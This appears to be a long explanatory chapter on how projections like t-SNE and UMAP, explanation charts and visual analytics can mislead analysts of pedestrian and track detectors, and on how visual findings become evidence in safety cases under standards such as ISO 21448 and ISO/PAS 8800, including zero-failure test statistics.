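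Adding the same amount, $C$, to every squared distance multiplies the top of the fraction and every term in the sum by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. The factor cancels out, so the algorithm receives exactly the same probabilities and can produce the same set of pictures.

t-SNE can draw the same two well-separated clusters whether two groups of images are clearly separated or barely separated relative to the distances within each group. For example, if the squared distance between images is 1 within a group and 4 between groups, each image is twice as far from the other group as from its own. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes them 1,001 and 1,004, so the other group is only 0.15 percent farther away than the image's own, but t-SNE can still draw the same plot.

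Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, turn this property into theorems. They measure separation with the silhouette score. If $a$ is an item's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the item's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the data is the average over all items. In the example it falls from 0.5 to about 0.0015.

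Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered data set has "impostors" that allow exactly the same t-SNE pictures at every perplexity, but whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. Even a picture with a perfect score of 1 can come from data whose clusters are barely separated. They also prove that any two pictures t-SNE can produce for a given number of points can come from two data sets with almost identical distances. When they took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most 1 percent, they got strikingly different pictures.

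The theorems show what can happen but not how often. They apply to pictures that the algorithm can't improve by moving the points slightly, and the constructed data may need almost as many dimensions as there are points, whereas a detector's latent vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than there are images. Earlier proofs showed that t-SNE displays clusters when the data contain sufficiently compact and well-separated ones. The impostors preserve the order of each point's neighbours, so their groups are also real, but very faint. An analyst who sees two islands therefore can't tell from the picture how distinct the groups are.

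Many people first reduce their data with PCA, which breaks the exact cancellation. Even so, Bergam and colleagues found in experiments that data sets with very different degrees of separation could produce similar pictures.

UMAP has a related weakness. It measures distances from each point relative to that point's nearest neighbour, so even an isolated point gets a strong link to another point. Bergam and colleagues have no proofs for UMAP, but in their experiments it drew clear clusters for an impostor version of real cell data and was unstable when all points were almost equally far apart. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis, warns against overconfidence in UMAP's pictures and recommends validating any insight by experiment.

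### Outliers that disappear into the crowd

Hidden outliers may be worse for safety work than exaggerated clusters, because the most unusual failure is sometimes the one that matters. An exaggerated cluster at least prompts an analyst to investigate.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and all the other points by the greatest distance among those others. (If the others are very tightly packed, they divide by 1 instead.) They prove that in a large t-SNE picture this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. The ratio stays low because t-SNE assigns every point a minimum share of the total probability, and can only reproduce that share by placing the point near others.

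In a test on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept the frauds mostly apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. t-SNE could likewise mix a rare type of missed pedestrian with ordinary ones, and an analyst who saw no separate cluster might conclude that the failures had nothing in common.

A single point can also make t-SNE hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others. It became the nearest neighbour of most points and pulled them together, so t-SNE no longer showed the two clusters, although PCA still did. UMAP was less affected by one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

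A projection's settings and starting positions can also mislead an analyst. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined a variant of t-SNE for networks of linked items and showed that one of its settings can reverse which neighbours count as close. The effect of that setting varied widely, and one of the six layouts hardly moved. Random starting positions alone typically shifted the layout by 17 to 27 percent of its size. Repeating a projection with several settings and starting positions is an easy way to check how much the layout depends on them, but a cluster that appears in every run may still be exaggerated.

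### How people use these pictures

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, looked at 21,249 publications from outside computing, mathematics and engineering that cite dimensionality reduction methods. They then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common, especially when researchers read conclusions directly off the plot. One well-known mistake is to assume that two clusters are similar because they appear close together. Researchers also used the same kind of plot to confirm what they expected and to suggest new hypotheses, which makes it hard to tell which claims were tested independently.

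In the papers reviewed, simple linear projections such as PCA were much more common than t-SNE or UMAP. Specialists who build visual analytics systems rely more on these nonlinear methods, whose plots are harder to read correctly.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than a hundred visual analytics papers and found that researchers often used the two methods for tasks they don't support, such as judging the distance between clusters. Their interviews pointed to limited knowledge of the methods as the main reason, and earlier attempts to educate users had not worked. They suggest that software could choose a suitable projection automatically, though they admit this is controversial.

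Some experts think the criticism has gone too far. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 researchers, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) accept that some distortion is usually unavoidable. But they compare projections to microscopes and telescopes, which reveal things nobody thought to look for. Their own projections had revealed clusters of retracted papers, and they cite others that revealed wrong labels and duplicated samples. These findings are convincing because people could check each one without the projection, for example by looking up whether a paper had been retracted. De Bodt and colleagues say that hypotheses from a projection should be tested separately, so they and the critics disagree less about method than about how much to trust a projection before testing it.

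### What quality scores miss

A tool can report a quality score next to each projection. Stress, one of the oldest, compares the distances in the data, $d_{ij}$, with those on the screen, $\hat{d}_{ij}$. A common version is

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \hat{d}_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}.$$

Normalized stress measures how far the distances in a picture, $\hat{d}_{ij}$, differ from those in the original data, so zero is a perfect score. Doubling the size of the picture doubles every $\hat{d}_{ij}$ and changes the score, although the picture shows the same thing. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) examines this problem, which also affects KL divergence, the measure that t-SNE minimises. An analyst who compares two methods by stress may therefore be measuring little more than how large each one draws its output.

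Two other measures are based on neighbours. Trustworthiness falls when points that are close together on the screen are far apart in the data, and continuity falls when the projection separates points that are close in the data. Both depend on the order of each point's neighbours, so they can't detect the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe. An impostor dataset has the same neighbour order and the same picture as the original, so it must get the same score.

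van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, add that the values are hard to interpret on their own, since nobody can say whether a stress of 0.2 is good, and that the neighbour-based scores depend on how many neighbours the user chooses to count. The scores also don't explain why an expected cluster is missing. Their solution is to examine the list of neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it draws anything. If images with the same label are rarely neighbours in that list, the drawing can't bring them together. If they are neighbours there but appear far apart on the screen, the drawing is at fault. This tells an analyst whether to change the algorithm's settings or reconsider the expected grouping, but it requires labels and so can't help with a weakness that nobody has named.

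Newer measures target what people look at. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) points out that widely used scores cover only single points or pairs, while users often want to know about whole clusters. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) focuses on the gaps, which is sensible because a gap makes two clusters look separate.

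Failure analysis has a more direct safeguard. Once the analyst has named what the images in a red patch have in common, the tool can compute the miss rate on new images with that property. This test doesn't use the projection, so distortion in the projection can't affect the result. Weaknesses that the projection hid have no equally simple safeguard, but the analyst may still find them by running PCA, searching the metadata or looking through randomly chosen failures.

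### Explanations that people misread

Charts that explain a model's output can mislead even when they are accurate, if the analyst misunderstands what they measure. SHAP, a popular tool, divides a prediction among the inputs to show how far each one pushed the result up or down. A long bar for "night" means that the model's output depended heavily on that input, but an analyst can easily misread it as showing that darkness caused the error or that the model was right to rely on that input.

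In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to find out whether such charts helped them notice common problems with data and models. The charts came from SHAP and from a tool that builds a model from separate curves, one for each input, so that users can inspect them. Many participants trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study covered models for tables, not images, so it doesn't measure how often engineers misread heatmaps, but it does show that professional experience with data is not enough to prevent these mistakes.

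A stricter test of understanding is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used feature visualisations, which are computer-generated images designed to make one part of a network respond as strongly as possible, and which often look like dense, dreamlike textures. Participants studied some of these images and then chose which of two photographs would strongly activate the same part of the network.

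Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with the artificial images, where guessing would give 50. In other trials, they saw ordinary photographs that also produced a strong response, and accuracy rose to 92 percent. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. With only one example to study, accuracy was 65 percent for an artificial image and 73 percent for a photograph. The artificial images were informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline.

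Later in 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues found in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that feature visualisations helped people judge what causes a network's response only a little, and had no clear advantage over other kinds of example, including photographs. Supporters of feature visualisation could argue that its purpose is to show what causes a response, which a photograph full of irrelevant detail can't do. To test this, the researchers showed participants a photograph with a square patch covering one of two places, and asked which patch would change the network's response more. Participants were right 60 percent of the time without any explanation, 68 percent with feature visualisations, and 66 or 67 percent with the other kinds of example.

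Both experiments used a network design from 2014, so their scores are dated. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the prediction task with nine vision models and more than 130,000 human responses in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than the 2014 design, and some seemed harder. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed a more basic problem in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering networks so that the feature visualisations showed arbitrary patterns while the networks behaved normally on ordinary images. A result this extreme requires tampering with the network, but it means that a convincing visualisation doesn't guarantee that the network treats real input as the visualisation suggests.

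Photographs work well in these experiments, and visual analytics tools already show them whenever an analyst clicks on a bar. But photographs can still be misread. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues saw only failures, and they gave mistaken descriptions. Borowski and colleagues' participants also saw the examples that produced the weakest responses, which makes it easier to see how these differ from the examples that produced the strongest. A tool could offer the same kind of comparison by showing pedestrians a detector found next to similar ones it missed.

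Analysts can also easily use the prediction task. Suppose an analyst believes that the construction worker's clothes trigger SMIRK's filter. Before running the simulation with the worker in a business suit, the analyst can write down how many of the misses should disappear. Two colleagues can make their own predictions, one who has seen only the explanation and one who has seen nothing. If the second predicts as accurately as the first, the explanation added little to what people would have guessed without it.

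## How does a visual finding become evidence in a safety argument?

A visual finding becomes evidence when someone explains why it bears on a particular claim. Engineers set out this explanation in the safety case. For example, a picture of a missed pedestrian might mean that the detector is dangerous, that the label is wrong, or that a recent repair didn't work, and engineers can't tell which from the picture alone.

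### The parts of a safety case

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a tree. The top is the claim that the product is safe, and the bottom is the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects each level to the next. It often depends on assumptions that the engineers accept without proving them in that part of the case. The context specifies what the claims refer to, such as the version of the model and the roads the car will drive on.

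Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) are the two common ways of drawing the tree. They differ mainly in what they call the parts, according to *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023). GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions, while people who use only the three basic elements of CAE put this information in the text. The table below applies both notations to a simplified example from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), about a detector for stop signs on British roads.

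| Part | Name in GSN | Name in CAE | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | The detector finds stop signs within 80 metres in at least 95 percent of video frames |
| Argument | Strategy | Argument | Show that it does so in each kind of weather and light the car may meet |
| Evidence | Solution | Evidence | Results on test images prepared by people outside the development team |
| Context | Context | In the text | Roads in the UK, seen through this car's camera |
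| Assumption | Assumption | In the text | Artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does |

A defeater can apply to the claim, the evidence or the assumption. If the detector misses stop signs in a fifth of the frames on a drive, that counts against the claim. Wrong labels on the test images would make the evidence unreliable. If real rain leaves drops on the lens and artificial rain doesn't, the assumption fails, and good results on artificial rain no longer support the claim.

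An argument drawn as a tree can still be unsound. Wolny and colleagues describe a problem with the word "sufficient". Engineers may divide a claim of sufficient safety into claims that the training data are sufficiently good and the model is sufficiently correct. But how good the data must be depends on how correct the model has to be, so engineers can't settle either claim without the other. Wolny and colleagues find broad support for safety cases among safety researchers, but acknowledge that the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak."

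### From a hazard to a measurement

KI-Absicherung, the project that produced the street scenes for the ScrutinAI pedestrian study, tried to build the whole chain from hazard to evidence for pedestrian detection. It ran from 2019 to 2022, with 24 partners and a budget of 41 million euros. The approach, as Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, presents it, has roughly five steps:

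1. Analyse what could go wrong on the road, for example that the car fails to brake because it hasn't detected a pedestrian.
2. Derive safety goals from these hazards, and requirements for the detector from the goals.
3. List the weaknesses of neural networks that could cause the detector to break a requirement. The project called these safety concerns.
4. For each concern, choose a metric and a measure that should reduce the problem.
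5. Use the metric to test whether the measure worked, and enter the result as evidence in a GSN diagram.

One of Hüger's examples is brittleness, the tendency of a network to fail when something disturbs the image. The requirement is that the detector still performs well under reasonable disturbances, which the engineers derive from the operational design domain and the camera's specifications. The metric is the detector's score on corrupted images. One countermeasure is AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each image. The evidence is the score on 14 kinds of corruption absent from the network's training.

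The project developed and evaluated about 80 such measures. The developer of each measure worked with a "test buddy" and a "safety buddy", and the result included a small GSN argument. This was sensible because a machine learning specialist can show that a score went up, but someone also has to say which requirement the score supports and how high it needs to be.

Michael Mock, one of ScrutinAI's developers, co-wrote the project's account of its method, *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021), which describes a safety case that starts from risks and rests on evidence. In the ScrutinAI paper, Haedecke and colleagues call improving the model during the analysis a "building block" for an overall argument, but they don't state the claim it would support or the score that would be good enough.

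Engineers also need reasons to trust the method that produced the evidence. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, lists four conditions: the method must measure what the claim needs, it must be known to work, it must be applied correctly, and its results must be documented. The second condition is the hardest for visual analytics to meet, because most published case studies show one successful analysis but don't report how often analysts succeed. If a method's record is uncertain, an assessor can still accept a finding from it when a separate test confirms that finding.

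### Turning a concern into a pass-or-fail test

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* develops the same idea into a table that engineers fill in. Schnitzer and colleagues applied it to a driverless regional train, specifically to a network that marks which pixels in the camera image belong to the track. The engineers list the relevant concerns, divide each one into specific goals, and write requirements that the system either meets or fails. They then apply metrics and fix what fails until the system meets every requirement. Each row also records when in development the work takes place.

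For inaccurate labels, the table includes checks on both people and data. Labellers must pass a test on the guidelines, because one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. Human inspectors must review more than a set percentage of the labels. The engineers also train the same kind of network twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately damaged ones, and require that

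$$|PI_{F_{acc}}(D_{test}) - PI_{F_{inacc}}(D_{test})| \leq \varepsilon.$$

$PI$ is the chosen performance score, $F_{acc}$ and $F_{inacc}$ are the two networks, and $D_{test}$ is a separate set of accurately labelled images. The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the engineers will accept, and they must set it before the test. A small difference means labelling errors of this kind do little harm.

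One requirement for synthetic images is that the network scores about as well on them as on real images. Schnitzer and colleagues don't consider similar scores enough, because the scores depend heavily on which images the engineers choose. They also compare how strongly the network's neurons respond to the two kinds of image. If the patterns differ by more than a set amount, the synthetic data are questionable even if the scores match.

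For robustness, the network must reach a threshold under each listed condition separately, such as dust on the lens or bad weather. This is stricter than requiring a good average, but it can still miss failures that occur when conditions combine. In the constructed example of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector missed 10.8 percent of people at night and 30 percent of those in dark clothing at night. It would pass a 12 percent limit for night, and only someone who had already found the combination would know to list it. Visual analytics can help by suggesting conditions to add to the list.

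Schnitzer and colleagues don't set the thresholds, and say that experts in safety, AI and the application have to agree on them. They also say that the method doesn't estimate how likely the system is to cause harm. It shows that engineers have dealt with the concerns on their list, but not how often the train will fail to detect the track.

### What the current standards require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides a "general argument framework" for hazards that come from poor specification or performance rather than a breakdown. A typical example is a detector that overlooks people in dark clothing. Developers need to find the scenarios in which the system is unsafe, reduce the risk in those they know about, and keep the number of unknown ones small. The published edition dates from 2022,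 and a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in vehicles. In a passage quoted by the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, it explains that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk from AI. It instead gives principles for building a safety argument for each project. Hawkins lists many of its requirements, and several of them create work for a visual analyst:

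- Developers must analyse the data for shortcomings that could lead to a violation of the safety requirements.
- They must report any conditions in which the AI system doesn't meet its requirements to the people responsible for the larger system.
- Every test case needs criteria for passing and failing.
- Testing must give confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, as well as showing that it meets its requirements.

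None of these items requires visual analytics, so a developer can also meet them with automated searches and ordinary tests. ISO now lists the 2024 document for revision and is preparing a series of full standards, including *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements.

Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* announced that KI-Absicherung's results would go to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee, and Wolny and colleagues write that the published document reflects them. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a successor project that runs from March 2025 to February 2028, with 24 partners and a budget of 34.5 million euros. It again uses pedestrian detection, in three test cases of increasing difficulty, but it combines real and synthetic data and extends the safety argument to monitoring after the car is on the road.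 Fraunhofer IKS is also working on a formal way to show that a safety argument is valid and to quantify how far the system meets its safety requirements. These are aims, and the project still has more than a year to run.

### Four jobs for a visual finding

In a safety argument, a visual finding can reveal a hazard, show a gap in the test data, support a diagnosis or help check a repair. Each use affects the safety case differently and requires different follow-up work.

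| Job | Example | Effect on the safety case | What is still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hazard | An analyst using ScrutinAI found a large missed pedestrian in the middle of an image | Counts against a claim that the detector misses only people who are hard to see | How often this happens, and whether the car would still brake |
| Show a gap in the test data | Hüger's 2026 sample of 1,000 driving frames held two night scenes | Removes the support for claims about night driving | More images taken at night |
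| Support a diagnosis | A brain scan network's score changed with the radiologist whose labels counted as correct | Suggests that some apparent errors come from the labels | An experiment that changes the suspected cause |
| Check a repair | The traffic light detector scored higher on red lights after retraining | Supports a claim that a known weakness is smaller | Images that nobody used to find the weakness |

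The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If an analyst wrongly reports a hazard or a gap, the team loses some time checking it. A wrong diagnosis may lead developers to repair something that wasn't broken, and wrongly reporting that a repair worked could put an unsafe car on the road. An odd-looking cluster is therefore enough to justify investigating a possible hazard, but closing an investigation should require stronger evidence.

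Analysts most need to see the data when diagnosing a network's weaknesses. Görge and colleagues used ScrutinAI to examine uncertainty in the labels before deciding which weaknesses were real. Without this step, a developer might retrain a network to correct errors that exist only in the labels, then present the new score as progress in a safety case.

Developers can often find gaps in the data by counting. In Hawkins's example, a table of images by weather showed too few with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. These filled the gap in the table but introduced an assumption about artificial rain that the developers now have to defend in the safety case.

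### Why one failure can refute a claim and an empty search can't prove one

Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the detector finds every unobstructed pedestrian within 20 metres. One missed pedestrian disproves the claim if the distance and the label are right, but a thousand successful detections don't prove it, because the detector may miss the next pedestrian.

Most claims about neural networks allow some failures, as the 95 percent in Hawkins's example does, so a single miss can refute the reasoning behind a claim without refuting the claim itself. An engineer might accept a 2 percent miss rate because all the missed pedestrians seem to be far away or mostly hidden. Finding one large, clearly visible pedestrian among the misses would show that this reason is wrong, even though the rate is still 2 percent.

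How much an empty search shows depends on how likely it was to find a weakness. Let $w$ be the probability, before the search, that the detector has a serious weakness nobody knows about, and $s$ the probability that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is

$$\frac{w(1-s)}{1-ws}.$$

If a model has a 50 percent chance of having a hidden weakness, and a search has a 50 percent chance of finding that weakness if it exists, then finding nothing lowers the chance of a weakness from 50 to 33 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding it, the chance would fall to 9 percent. It would fall to zero only if the search were certain to find any weakness.

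Published studies rarely give a value for $s$ that would apply to a new detector. The automated method GH-ESD found 90 percent of the weak slices in its benchmark, but experts had already identified those slices. A team could estimate $s$ for its own analysts by planting weaknesses. For example, it might train a detector without any images of wheelchair users and see whether an analyst who hasn't been told finds the problem. The estimate would apply to weaknesses of about the same size and difficulty as the planted ones.

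One goal in the Landscape method is worded too strongly. Schnitzer and colleagues propose searching for unlisted conditions that make the network perform badly, and they word the goal as having shown "no unknown weaknesses" in its robustness. The search can show only that it found none. To meet the goal, they require only a minimum score on the difficult images that the search produces.

### The forty missed pedestrians as a safety case

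The ScrutinAI pedestrian study shows what separates a useful finding from a sound safety argument. Its analyst found forty missed pedestrians, 36 of them at the edges of the image, and the project made improvements for its next release. A hasty team might turn this into the following safety case:

- **Claim:** The new release detects nearby, unobstructed pedestrians reliably enough for use.
- **Context:** City streets, with the project's definition of the most critical category.
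- **Argument:** The analysis found the causes of the misses, and the developers dealt with them.
- **Evidence:** The forty images, the analyst's two conclusions, and the report of improvements.
- **Assumption:** The synthetic images resemble what the car's camera will see.

Haedecke and colleagues did not make this case, and it has several defeaters. One is that the forty misses are given without the total number of such pedestrians in the test images. The detector missed 10 percent of them if there were 400, but only 0.1 percent if there were 40,000, so whether the claim is plausible may depend on the total.

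The images were also synthetic, so both the detector's failures and its successes may differ on real streets. The detector may have missed the large figure in the middle because of something in how the software drew it that no real pedestrian would share. Real streets may also contain people whom the software never drew and the detector would miss. The same few computer-generated figures may also appear many times, so forty misses may involve fewer than forty different figures. An analyst could use ScrutinAI's identifiers to check for repeats.

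Relabelling is a subtler problem. The analyst reasonably objected that some people in the critical category were almost invisible. Suppose that there were 2,000 unobstructed pedestrians in the category, that the project removed all 36 at the edges, and that the new detector found two of the four others. These numbers are made up, apart from the forty misses and their positions:

| | Original labels | Revised labels |
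|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 40 of 2,000 missed (2.0%) | 4 of 1,964 missed (0.2%) |
| New detector | 38 of 2,000 missed (1.9%) | 2 of 1,964 missed (0.1%) |

A report that compared the old detector on the original labels with the new detector on the revised labels would show a fall from 2.0 to 0.1 percent, but almost all of that fall would come from the change in labels. To measure how much the detector improved, an assessor has to compare both detectors on the same labels. Here, that difference is two pedestrians.

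The revised labels may still be better for judging this detector. But if the developers exclude the 36 people at the edges from one claim, another part of the safety case has to cover them, perhaps with evidence that a side camera detects them in time.

The argument also uses an analysis of the old detector to support a claim about the new one. Retraining can correct one failure and introduce another, so the forty images can show where to look for failures in the new release but not how it performs.

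### Making the case stronger

The team can start by fixing the hypothesis before the next test. "The detector is better on large pedestrians" is too vague, because almost any result could be made to fit it. A usable version says which pedestrians count, how many misses are acceptable, and what happens if there are more:

- **Claim:** The new release misses fewer than 1 percent of nearby, unobstructed pedestrians whose whole body is in the image.
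- **Context:** The version of the detector, a written definition of "nearby", and the streets, light and weather in which the car may drive.
- **Argument:** The test pedestrians are a fair sample of those the car will meet, and the developers haven't seen the images, so the result is a fair guide to performance in use.
- **Evidence:** The detector missed none of 300 pedestrians in a new test. If it had missed one, the claim would have failed.
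- **Separate claim:** Another sensor detects people who are partly outside the image.

This claim does not explain why the old detector missed large pedestrians. If the team wants to include an explanation, it has to test that explanation separately.

The team also needs a record of how it reached the hypothesis, so an assessor can repeat the analysis. ScrutinAI's text queries are easy to record, and anyone with the same table can rerun them. A box drawn around points on a chart is harder to reproduce from a screenshot, so the tool should save the list of selected pedestrians. In 2022, Haedecke and colleagues planned to track users' actions or notes and generate the final report from them, but hadn't yet built this.

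Jöckel and colleagues' framework, pyAC, keeps such records in notebooks, which are documents that combine text, working code and the code's output. One example notebook addresses the claim that labelling errors don't distort the test. It contains the code that looks for suspicious labels, the versions of the data and the model, and a written conclusion about what the result contributes to the claim. An assessor can read the explanation and rerun the code. An analyst could record a visual analysis in the same form, with every query and selection in order. The record should include those that led nowhere, because the number of comparisons affects how surprising a pattern is.

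Documenting every step of an analysis lets others check it, but doesn't correct mistakes such as a misread chart.

The last improvement is to test the detector on new images. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team prepare the final test images and deliberately include difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in poor light. This helps find failures, but it makes the overall score harder to interpret because difficult scenes are more common in the test than on the road. To estimate the miss rate in use, a team needs a sample with the same mix of conditions as the road, or has to weight the results to match that mix. Jöckel and colleagues also require that the test labels be correct. If the labellers overlooked a pedestrian, the detector could miss the same person without anyone counting the error.

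### What 300 trials without a miss can show

Suppose the detector has a true miss rate of $p$, and each trial is independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability of finding one pedestrian is $1-p$, and the probability of finding all of $n$ pedestrians is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With a miss rate of 1 percent, the detector would get through 300 trials without a miss only $0.99^{300} = 4.9$ percent of the time. With a higher miss rate, it would do so even less often. To find the exact limit, set the probability to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

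$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a detector has no misses in 300 independent trials, its miss rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The confidence describes the test method, which would wrongly pass a detector with a true miss rate above that limit less than 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular detector's miss rate is below 1 percent, which would also depend on what the team knew beforehand.

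For small miss rates, the limit after $n$ trials without a miss is close to $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing one below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 percent, so a single miss would have defeated the claim above.

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that safe.trAIn, the project behind the Landscape method's train example, considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning a 1 percent chance that the function fails when the train needs it. Three hundred suitable trials would only just support such a claim, and a stricter target would soon require a very large test.

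The limit also assumes that the team runs the test once. Suppose it tests five versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 1 percent, and each on 300 new pedestrians. The chance that at least one version passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^5 \approx 22 \text{ percent}.$$

A safety case that mentions only the version that passed would give an assessor far too much confidence. This is another reason to record every test, including the failures.

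### Why video frames are not independent trials

When a detector is tested on video of one pedestrian, the later frames add very little evidence because they show the same person, clothes and street in nearly the same light. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 300 frames in ten seconds. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all 300, the calculation above would seem to put the miss rate below 1 percent, but the test shows only that the detector can find this pedestrian, not how many others it would miss.

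A detector can meet Hawkins's stop sign requirement and still miss whole signs. If a car passes 100 signs and records 20 frames of each, it has 2,000 frames. One detector might miss one frame of every sign, and another might miss all 20 frames of five signs. Both miss 100 frames and meet the 95 percent requirement, but the second makes the car drive past five stop signs. An engineer who assumed that the frames were independent would dismiss this danger, because a detector with a 5 percent miss rate would then miss all 20 frames of a sign with probability $0.05^{20}$, or about one in $10^{26}$.

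Statisticians often allow for related observations by estimating how many independent ones they are worth. With $n$ frames in total, $m$ frames of each pedestrian, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for frames of the same pedestrian, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 300 frames without a miss, made up of 30 frames of each of ten pedestrians, this gives the following approximate limits:

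| Correlation between frames | Effective number of trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test without misses has no failures to compare, so the team would have to estimate the correlation from other tests. Counting each pedestrian once is simpler and safer. The team decides beforehand what the detector must do during an encounter, such as finding the person in enough frames for the car to stop in time, and records each encounter as a single success or failure.

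Even separate encounters may not be independent. Ten people filmed on the same wet evening share the weather and the camera, and many encounters in a simulator may share the same pedestrian figure. The SMIRK test had 202,712 pedestrian appearances but only three figures. The number of trials depends on the claim. Those appearances test many combinations of distance and angle for a claim about the three figures, but they provide only three trials for a claim about pedestrians in general. Even if the figures had been chosen at random and the detector had never missed them, the upper limit on the share of people it would fail to detect would have been $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63 percent.

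## Can the people who must judge a safety argument follow it?

In the 2021 survey by Houben and colleagues, Schulz wrote that visual analytics lets engineers build a safety argument from steps people can understand. Whether this is true depends on who the people are, because the analyst who explores the data, the assessor who checks the safety case and the official who decides whether the system may operate see very different amounts of the evidence.

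### What each reader sees

In the constructed example of 10,000 pedestrians, the analyst opened the images of all 60 missed people in dark clothing at night and considered both distance and contrast as explanations. The assessor might get one bar chart, four of the images and a sentence giving low contrast as the cause. The official might get a single line saying that the team found a weakness at night and repaired it.

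These readers also use safety cases for different purposes. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers use them to show that they took the risks into account, regulators to check compliance before approval, and auditors to hold people accountable as the system changes.

The analyst's understanding comes largely from interacting with the data, which a screenshot can't reproduce. The choice of screenshots can also mislead. Suppose that 40 of the 60 missed pedestrians blend into the background and the other 20 are clearly visible. An analyst who wants to illustrate the contrast explanation will naturally pick four images that fit it. If the assessor asks for four random images instead, the chance that all of them fit is

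$$\frac{40}{60} \cdot \frac{39}{59} \cdot \frac{38}{58} \cdot \frac{37}{57} \approx 19 \text{ percent}.$$

With ten random images, it is about 1 percent. An assessor therefore does not need to learn to use the tool to discover that the explanation is incomplete.

### Easy to read, persuasive and valid

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition under which a safety case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". An argument is comprehensible if readers can follow it, compelling if it convinces them, and valid (logicians would say "sound") if the evidence supports the claim. An argument can have any of these properties without the others.

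| Argument | Easy to read? | Persuasive? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK's filter tends to reject men, because most of its extra misses were of males | Yes | Probably | No, the test included only one man |
| The miss rate fell from 2.0 to 0.1 percent after relabelling, so the detector improved | Yes | Yes | No, almost all of the fall came from the new labels |
| The detector had no misses in 300 independent trials, so its miss rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence | Only with some statistics | Perhaps not to a layperson | Yes |

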